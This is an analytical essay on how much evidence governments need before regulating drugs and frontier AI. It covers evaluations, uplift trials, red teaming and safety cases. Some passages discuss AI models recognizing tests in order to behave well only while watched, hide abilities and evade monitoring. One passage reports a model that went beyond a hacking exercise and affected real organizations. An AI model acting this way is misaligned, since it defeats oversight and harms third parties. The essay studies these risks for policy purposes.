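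Required trials also produce knowledge that companies have little reason to pay for. A firm whose drug is selling gains nothing by discovering that it does not work, though patients and insurers would benefit from knowing. Even doctors who prescribe a drug for an unapproved use rely on earlier trials for information about its doses and side effects. A third reply is that credible tests give people the confidence to use good products, as the aviation industry argued in favor of inspection in the 1920s. The evidence for this is weaker, since no comparable country has recently abolished its effectiveness rule.

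Both the evidence standard and slow review caused the delays. According to the review for emergency physicians, only 2% or 3% of new drugs were introduced first in the United States in the 1980s, but 60% were by 1998, even though Congress had not repealed the effectiveness rule. Faster decisions probably account for much of the change, though accelerated approval also helped. By delaying drugs, the law almost certainly caused some deaths, but the studies do not establish that it caused more deaths than it prevented. A better-funded FDA could have avoided some of those deaths without asking for less evidence.

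Peltzman and Wardell had published their findings by 1973, but for the next fifteen years the FDA made no change as large as accelerated approval. Nobody could name the patients who had died for lack of a drug that a company had quietly abandoned. Hooper, a consultant to drug companies, describes recommending in private meetings that they stop work on treatments for brain and ovarian cancer. The people those drugs might have helped never learned that the drugs existed. AIDS patients could name the drugs they wanted and the people who had died, and the FDA acted within days of their protest. The changes of 1997, 2016 and 2026 followed no comparable event. By then companies consistently wanted cheaper approval, Congress favored speed, and no identifiable group stood to lose when the FDA asked for one trial instead of two.

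## How much evidence a government needs before it makes a rule

Peltzman published his study of the 1962 drug law eleven years after the law passed. He needed years of data on drug development under the law, so Congress had to decide without his evidence. Governments face a similar difficulty with advanced AI, and people disagree about how much a government should know before it requires anything of developers.

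*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI models improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and major laws take years to pass. Acting early may entrench a rule that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk. The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say which mistake is worse.

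The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. The 2025 edition found clear evidence of harm from AI-assisted scams and fake sexual images, but only partial evidence on hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control. Most of the dispute is about these less certain risks. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

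### Tying policy to evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, saying that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". He also asked researchers for advice, which they gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

One argument is that AI offers large benefits as well as risks, so a rule should be proportionate to the risk it addresses. On this view, governments should concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. The evidence on marginal risk is incomplete, partly because developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Governments should therefore adopt policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure rules and incident reports, and use what they learn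 to write better rules later.

How long this approach would delay stricter rules depends on what counts as evidence. Medical policy often gives priority to randomized trials, but Bommasani and colleagues also accept simulations, forecasts and comparisons with past technologies. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Under this definition, a government can act against a harm that has not happened yet. But the nuclear example overstates how well anyone can forecast AI harms, because nobody has a theory of how an AI model will behave that is as well tested as the physics used to calculate an explosion.

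### Why a high bar may favor delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding too much evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get. Their main premise is that the evidence governments see is skewed, partly because developers know the most about what goes wrong with their systems and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a clean record can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it.

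Another premise is that companies gain from delay and have some influence over the people who might contradict them. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that most of the computer science professors it examined had worked for or received money from large technology companies. If a government acts only on strong evidence, a developer has less reason to look for dangers or write them down. Lawyers already warn companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help the other side in court.

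Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them assess risks and report the results. Ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule immediately, because the rule would help governments learn about the risk.

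This is closer to Bommasani's position than the title suggests. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticize, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors demanded a "high evidentiary standard" only for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues mainly object that the article's goals, such as a taxonomy of risks, were so vague that opponents of regulation could use them to stall. They also point out that the article did not disclose five authors' ties to companies. It should have, but the ties do not make its argument wrong. Casper and Bommasani have since both contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposal for outside audits, although contributors did not have to endorse every claim in it.

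The distinction between process and substance is less useful for judging how much a rule burdens developers. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an outside risk assessment could delay a release if the developer had to wait for the result. Casper and colleagues include both in the 15 process rules they recommend. In reply to concerns about the burden, they say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for the largest developers, but a weaker one for small developers that have made no such promise.

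### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Casper et al. and Bommasani et al. both use the tobacco industry as a warning. By the mid-1950s, several large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer or early death. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty and supported organizations calling for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and two years later the government's first rule required only a line on each pack saying that smoking might be hazardous.

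This history is a strong argument for independent research and for making companies disclose what they know. It is a weaker argument for acting on thin evidence, because by 1964 the government had enough evidence to justify strong measures and chose a weak one. Casper and colleagues could reply that this is their point, since a determined industry can always ask for one more study. If so, the remedy is to decide in advance how much evidence is enough, rather than to accept less evidence.

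The oil industry is a closer parallel to AI because the main evidence was a forecast. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. Oil companies later made fairly accurate projections while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outside experts with access to this work could have given governments better evidence much earlier.

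The internet is an example of how early design choices can be hard to reverse. Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had known for years about the kind of weaknesses it exploited, but by the time the internet became a commercial network, fixing its basic design was no longer practical.

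Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to equate AI companies with tobacco or oil companies. Some commenters on their draft still thought the comparison was unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. These practices do provide openness, but the companies decide how much. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score was 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about the effects of their models after release.

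All three cases also share a selection problem. The warnings turned out to be right in each of them, so they show that waiting can be disastrous but not how often it is. A fair comparison would include false alarms. In 1977, for instance, the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. It repealed that requirement in 2000, after researchers found that the cancer arose in a way that did not apply to people.

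### The case against approval before release

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced AI models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds that slow approval of drugs has led to deaths and that slow approval of AI could do even more harm. A general-purpose AI model has far more uses than a drug, from reading medical scans to finding security flaws, so delaying its release could slow progress across the economy. The article adds that large companies can survive a slow approval process better than startups, and that requiring approval for tools that generate speech may violate the First Amendment.

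The drug comparison supports part of this argument. The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. Most of those years go to research and trials, not FDA review. But even a review as long as the FDA's 2018 median, about ten months, would take up most of a model's useful life.

The claim that delay would do more harm than AI has been shown to do so far is harder to assess. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should not make new kinds of rules until they understood AI's marginal risks, which he said were still largely hypothetical. But the benefits lost by delaying a model would also have to be forecast, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* does not estimate them. Someone who rejects forecasts of harm as too speculative to justify a rule cannot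 consistently use forecasts of lost benefits to defeat it. People could also keep using existing models while a new one waited for approval, so they would lose only the improvement during the delay, which is much less than a patient loses while waiting for the first effective treatment for a disease.

These critics object more to giving officials a veto than to gathering evidence. The same article supports voluntary testing, common standards and information-sharing. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also favors light-touch rules that address core concerns, and notes that heavier rules would have to survive a presidential veto. Their main disagreement with Casper and colleagues about evidence-gathering is whether the government should make it compulsory.

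### How evidence stays scarce without a duty to test

Suppose no law requires developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons. A developer that runs the test gains a little reassurance if it finds nothing, but if it finds a danger, it may have to delay its product, and the result could be used against it in a lawsuit. Some developers therefore skip the test or keep the result private. Legislators considering a testing law then find little evidence of danger and decide that the law isn't justified. Because testing is still not required, they have just as little evidence a year later.

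In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute values the FDA partly as a producer of information. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people did not know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. The institute takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency.

The history of drugs and chemicals largely supports Kapczynski's point. Upjohn sold Panalba for more than a decade without good evidence that it worked, and the EPA often needed evidence of a chemical's risk before it could require the tests that would provide it. But outsiders can produce evidence without a duty to test when they are able to study the product themselves, as they did in Hill's streptomycin trial and the studies that linked smoking to cancer.

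Independent researchers can gather only some of the evidence about AI themselves. Anyone can experiment with a public model, and voluntary tests have produced useful evidence, including the results that led companies to add biological safeguards. But Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than the public can use. Independent researchers cannot build their own versions, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The circularity argument is therefore strongest for unreleased models, training data and internal incidents, which only the developer can examine.

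Lawsuits do not reliably reveal this information. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that people who sue over AI systems often lose before trial because of a similar circular problem. They need evidence to obtain a company's records, but they can only get that evidence from the records.

### Rules that only seek evidence

A government can cite gaps in its knowledge to justify a rule that only seeks evidence. California, New York and Illinois have enacted AI laws centered on disclosure and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers agree on, asks governments for more of this kind of reporting. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for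 a standardized, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report incidents and letting users do so voluntarily. They also recommend starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, because broad criteria in other fields have hidden important reports among trivial ones. Companies and professionals often fail to report even when they have to. Reports come after the event, so they offer little protection against a first catastrophe unless near misses precede it.

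Disclosure rules can reveal test results before release, but those results may not prove much, because a company that designs and describes its own tests can make them look reassuring. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of audit, based on how much the auditors must take on trust. An audit at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels.

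Giving researchers access to a model allows people with no stake in the result to test it. To find out whether a model's safeguards work, researchers often have to try to break them, which many companies' terms of service forbid. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a "safe harbor" to protect such work if done in good faith.

But more information does not always help. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on AI policy, describes a danger called information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying more technical material than officials can evaluate.

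Whether a government should seek evidence first or act immediately depends largely on timing. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and prevent $100 billion of harm if a danger is real. The rule is worth adopting if the chance that the danger is real is above 10%. Suppose also that a reporting duty costing $100 million would reveal whether the danger is real.

If officials put the chance at 5%, adopting the rule immediately would lose $5 billion on average. Requiring reports first, and adopting the rule only if they confirmed the danger, would gain $4.4 billion on average, as long as the reports came before the harm. A reporting duty can therefore be worthwhile even when the evidence is too weak to justify the rule.

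If officials put the chance at 20%, adopting the rule immediately would gain $10 billion on average. Requiring reports first would gain $17.9 billion if they always came in time, but only $8.9 billion if the harm came first half the time. Waiting is better only if the reports have more than about a 56% chance of arriving before the harm. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly will doubt that the reports would arrive in time, and will see a law that only requires reports as a way to delay action. The government could also adopt the rule immediately and repeal it if the reports showed no danger, but that works only if the rule is easy to repeal.

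Some scholars call the pursuit of disclosure without real change "transparency washing". The 1966 cigarette label is a good example of an information rule hindering stronger regulation, since Bommasani and colleagues note that weak federal regulation overrode tougher state efforts. The 2006 supplements law is a less clear case, because the bill to require safety tests had already failed and compulsory reporting may have been all that reformers could get. In Europe, the 1981 list of chemicals did help bring about REACH, though it took 25 years.

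A government can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how it will respond to particular evidence. For example, a law might bar a developer from releasing a model without specified safeguards if tests show that the model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. People who disagree about how soon a model will reach that point can still agree on the response. Many AI companies have published voluntary "if-then" commitments of this kind, but each company can usually decide for itself whether its model meets the condition.

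## What AI evaluations can and cannot show as evidence

An if-then rule for AI needs a test that can determine whether a model meets the rule's condition. By the time Congress required well-controlled drug trials in 1962, researchers had spent decades learning how to run them. AI testing is much younger, and its methods are fairly good at showing that a model can do something dangerous but still poor at showing that it can't or won't.

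### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions, two years on

Under approval regulation, a regulator can refuse a product based on required tests. This works for drugs partly because of conditions that Carpenter and Ezell thought frontier AI did not yet meet in 2024. They thought some of these could change, and a few have.

A regulator needs a product it can define. A drug is the same molecule in every pharmacy, so reports about thousands of patients are all evidence about one product. But a developer can alter an AI model with further training, and customers can connect it to software that changes what it can do. This makes it hard to say when a changed model needs a new approval, or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. For example, in November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s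 hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards against hacking switched off, so it was slightly different from the version customers got later that month. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

The regulator also has to know which firms to watch. This condition is the closest to being met, because training a leading model is so expensive that few companies do it. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in a pilot study for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The condition is less fully met when a business adapts someone else's model, since that business may have neither the expertise nor the information to test it.

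The visibility of testing has improved the most. In 2024 developers documented their tests inconsistently, and some may not have documented internal tests at all. For the 2026 pilot, the four companies gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models. Akinai (2026), a Japanese news editor, reported that in October of that year Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team had, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

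But when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. The public can read METR's conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. Drug reviewers also see trade secrets, but the FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the company withholds data. METR depends on companies' consent. Government regulators also work on a larger scale. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

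Carpenter and Ezell considered enforceability one of the two greatest obstacles. A regulator would have to detect developers who work in secret or move abroad. Suppliers of computing power could notice large training runs because these runs need large data centers. Foreign rules can also become stricter over time. European drug regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA but later moved toward the American standard.

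A developer's internal use of a model is harder to regulate than its release. A drug harms nobody while it sits in a laboratory, but a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. A regulator that could only block release would have had no say in how Anthropic used these models internally.

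The other major obstacle was the lack of tests that measure the risk. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and roughly how often drugs cause it, but nobody had well-established indicators of catastrophic AI risk. Many more tests exist now, and some are far harder than those of 2024.

### From exam questions to simulated networks

The evidence that is easiest to produce is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can repeat it and compare models. But a model may have seen the questions in training, and developers may tune their models to the test. One remedy is to hide the questions, which Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* using a simulated market of AI companies, evaluators and customers. Hidden questions narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Because the market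 was simulated, this result is a hypothesis to check in real markets.

Scores can also depend on trivial details. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to a prompt's format made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Tasks that are harder for people may also not be harder for models. The security firm Irregular graded a set of hacking challenges from Easy to Elite. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on Hard than on Medium. It is therefore risky to infer that a model that fails one task cannot do a harder one.

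Red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, sometimes with automated tools, is less predictable. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to a bank stress test, since both cover only scenarios that somebody has imagined. OpenAI reports that when testers sought forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate per request is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. This figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts.

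Simulated environments come closer to real use. A cyber range is a network of computers built for a model to attack. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with a security firm. AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the network had stronger defenses than The Last Ones, and that nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin gives the median cost as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours.

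Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. But those conditions favored the models because the safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result is strong evidence that both models can take over a hardened network from that starting point if nobody interferes. The runs did not measure how often they would get in from outside against people trying to stop them.

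AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A test on one simulated network provides evidence mostly about the second ability.

The range has also lost much of its value for comparing models. AISI's chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer. A model that always succeeds gets the same score whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires, although time and cost still give some information. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).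 At that rate, the length would more than quadruple during a ten-month review like the FDA's.

Making a simulation more realistic may also make it more dangerous. AISI used to give models internet access during hacking tests, but this is no longer standard. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A test without internet access would probably not have revealed this behavior.

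Supervised use on real systems is another option. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), Britain's technology department and its National Cyber Security Centre say that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. They describe weekly sessions in which officials used leading models to look for flaws in the government's public code. This works for defensive uses, but a government can hardly test offensive uses by letting a model attack a real hospital.

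### Uplift studies, the nearest thing to a drug trial

Benchmarks and cyber ranges measure what a model does alone. An uplift study measures how much better people do with a model than without it, and researchers can randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, as in a drug trial.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

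The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a range from about 2% to 39%, and it applied to experienced programmers using the tools of the time. The finding more likely to last is that skilled programmers who had just done the work thought the tools had made them faster when they had been slower. Upjohn's testimonials for Panalba came from doctors who were relying on their own experience in much the same way.

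METR later tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and more people. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first study now seemed to work about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though a slowdown remained possible for both groups. METR considered these estimates unreliable because some programmers had refused to take part rather than risk working without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the experiment understated the benefit. The AIDS trials had a similar problem, because trials need people willing to join the comparison group, who become scarce once everyone believes the product works.

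By November 2026 METR was using Anthropic's internal data to study the effect of AI on the company's research, though METR thought much of the data had several plausible interpretations. In *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), ABC News reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. The 2025 trial tested much weaker tools on a different kind of work, so this report does not contradict it, but it does show that even a well-designed study can quickly become outdated.

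In biology, the worry is that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, then set them five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

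Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that difference could have been due to chance. In a pooled analysis, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

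This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. So few people finished the sequence that a trial of this size could reliably have detected only an increase of more than threefold. Detecting a doubling would have required more than 600 people. The tasks were also a surrogate endpoint, like CD4 counts in the AIDS trials, since nobody can ethically measure how many participants would go on to make a weapon. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released stronger models.

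### Outside reviews of companies' risk reports

Since late 2025 Anthropic has combined many kinds of evidence in reports on the risk from its own models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. METR saw unredacted drafts and, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with part of Anthropic's argument.

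Later reviews were more critical of the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of people who used them. METR (2026) replied that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse and that its own earlier research had shown how badly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on this report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

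*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automatic filter against chemical and biological misuse. Testing how well a filter works provides little assurance if the filter is not checking all the traffic it should.

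That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the misalignment risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

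METR described this review as light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing. A critical review published under those terms is more credible than a favorable one would have been.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because an argument that one model is too weak to do much harm does not carry over to a stronger one. The evidence for that argument comes from capability tests, and some of these are already too easy for current models. According to the same blog post, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish one strong model from another.

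### Why a clean record says little about rare disasters

Controlled trials are useful when the outcome is fairly common and one person's outcome doesn't affect another's. An uplift study can show whether AI helps novices grow cells because about half of them succeed without it. A catastrophe that happens once in a million uses will almost certainly not occur in a trial of 153 people. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, people without the model would catch the disease too, so they could not serve as a comparison group.

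The alternative is to run a model many times and count failures. Suppose that its true failure rate is p and that it passes n independent tests without failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). The highest failure rate that remains reasonably consistent with the record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

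e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%. To show that the rate is at most one in a million, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure. Even if all 43 of AISI's runs of Mythos 5 had gone well, the failure rate could still have been about 7%. A tester could therefore establish in 12 runs that a model can break into a network, but could not feasibly do enough runs in a five-month project to establish that it never misbehaves.

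The same limit applies to drug trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and it kills none of them, it might still kill one in 1,000. Regulators can accept that risk for a serious disease, because the deaths would come one at a time and they could withdraw the drug after the first few. If an AI model handles a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean a thousand failures a day. That rate is tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic.

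The three million tests also have to resemble real use and be independent of one another. Three million versions of the same few questions provide far less information than three million independent tests. Red teaming can't replace these tests because attackers look for the worst cases. They find failures much faster than random testing does, but when they find none, the result can't be converted into a failure rate.

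Passing a test is even weaker evidence if the model can recognize the test. Suppose that one model in ten would sabotage its developer's work if it got the chance, and that a test catches 95% of such models. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is a saboteur from 10% to about 0.6%. But if saboteurs can tell when they are being tested and behave well during the test, they all pass, and the chance stays at 10% no matter how many tests of the same kind are run.

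Cars, unlike drugs, can be built to behave better during a test than in normal use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. This came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model could develop similar behavior without anyone deliberately programming it, if its training rewards good conduct in situations that look like tests.

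Test recognition weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of danger. A model that breaks into Zero Energy is able to do so whether or not it knows that the network is fake, but a model that fails might be unable to do it or might be holding back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. METR (2026) had raised test recognition in March, in a review of an earlier report. Testers can make tests more realistic or study real use under supervision, but they have no direct way to confirm that a model did not recognize a test.

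### Statistical certificates and safety cases

Levy and Perl propose a way for regulators to use imperfect tests. They want AI systems to be certified much as aircraft are, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. A public authority would first decide how often an AI system may fail and over what range of inputs. A statistical tool would then estimate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, without needing access to its internal workings.

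The tool makes small random changes to an input and records how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time. It fits a bell curve to those measurements and uses the curve to estimate how often a change would cause a failure. This avoids running millions of tests, but it assumes the curve is still accurate far from its center, where there are few or no observations. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold. If extreme results are even moderately more common than a bell curve predicts, the true failure rate could be hundreds of times the estimate.

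The method covers many inputs by averaging the results and adding a margin of error, calculated with a formula that makes very few assumptions. At 95% confidence, a margin of one in a hundred requires about 15,000 sampled inputs, and a margin of one in a million requires about 1.5 trillion. By the 3/n rule, showing by testing that a system meets the aircraft standard of at most one failure in a billion hours would require about 340,000 years of failure-free operation. Aviation engineers instead meet the standard by analyzing how each part can fail and controlling how programmers write and check the code, but nobody can yet analyze the parts of a large neural network this way.

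The approach is most convincing for a narrow system with a well-defined task. Levy and Perl's example is automatic braking, where the inputs are road scenes and a failure is easy to recognize. They treat failures as random accidents and exclude deliberate attacks, so the approach doesn't cover much of what people fear from frontier models, such as criminals who choose their requests deliberately.

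A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its author divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. Anthropic's August report has much the same form. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably limit the damage from some other kinds of misalignment. The evidence includes experience with earlier models and experiments in which researchers trained models to be untrustworthy.

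This form can include evidence that a certificate has to leave out, and it lets a critic attack a particular step. It can also make a system seem safer than it is. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in ten. All three would fail together only one time in a thousand if the failures are independent, but possibly as often as one time in ten if they have a common cause. A model's ability to recognize tests is such a cause, because the model could use it to pass the check on its motives, hide its abilities and avoid the monitoring that the tests were meant to validate.

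A safety case has no built-in standard for passing, and the company with the most to gain usually writes it, so its value depends heavily on who reviews it. Anthropic included a review by its own model, Claude. Such a review can catch errors in the reasoning, but it cannot establish that Claude models are trustworthy.

Certificates and safety cases can work together. A monitoring filter has a fairly well-defined job, so a certificate could set an upper limit on how often it misses ordinary misuse, and that limit could support one claim in a safety case. Levy and Perl's separation of roles would also improve safety cases, since a public authority could decide how much risk is acceptable before a company argues that its model meets the standard.

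The authority would also have to decide what to do when it believes a company's conclusion but isn't convinced by the argument for it, as happened with METR in 2026. Under the 1962 drug law, the FDA must refuse a drug that probably works if the company's studies fail to show that it does. A regulator that applied this rule to AI would have rejected Anthropic's case for its February models while agreeing that they were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If the models were harmless, refusing them would deprive people of their benefits. But if the regulator waived the rule whenever it believed the conclusion, companies would have little reason to produce better evidence.

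## AI testing rules made before any large incident

Between October 2023 and March 2026, the US government, the European Union, California and New York all adopted rules on testing the most capable AI models. No AI disaster had killed large numbers of people, so these are further cases of standards rising without a catastrophe. But the increase was only partial, because none of the rules requires developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model.

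### Promises, and a reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

Companies wrote the first standards themselves. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts. That September, Anthropic published a policy that based the safeguards its models would need on their measured abilities, and OpenAI published a similar one in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

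A framework like this can cover every part of an evidence standard, but the company chooses the dangers to test for, the tests and the limits, and then judges the results.

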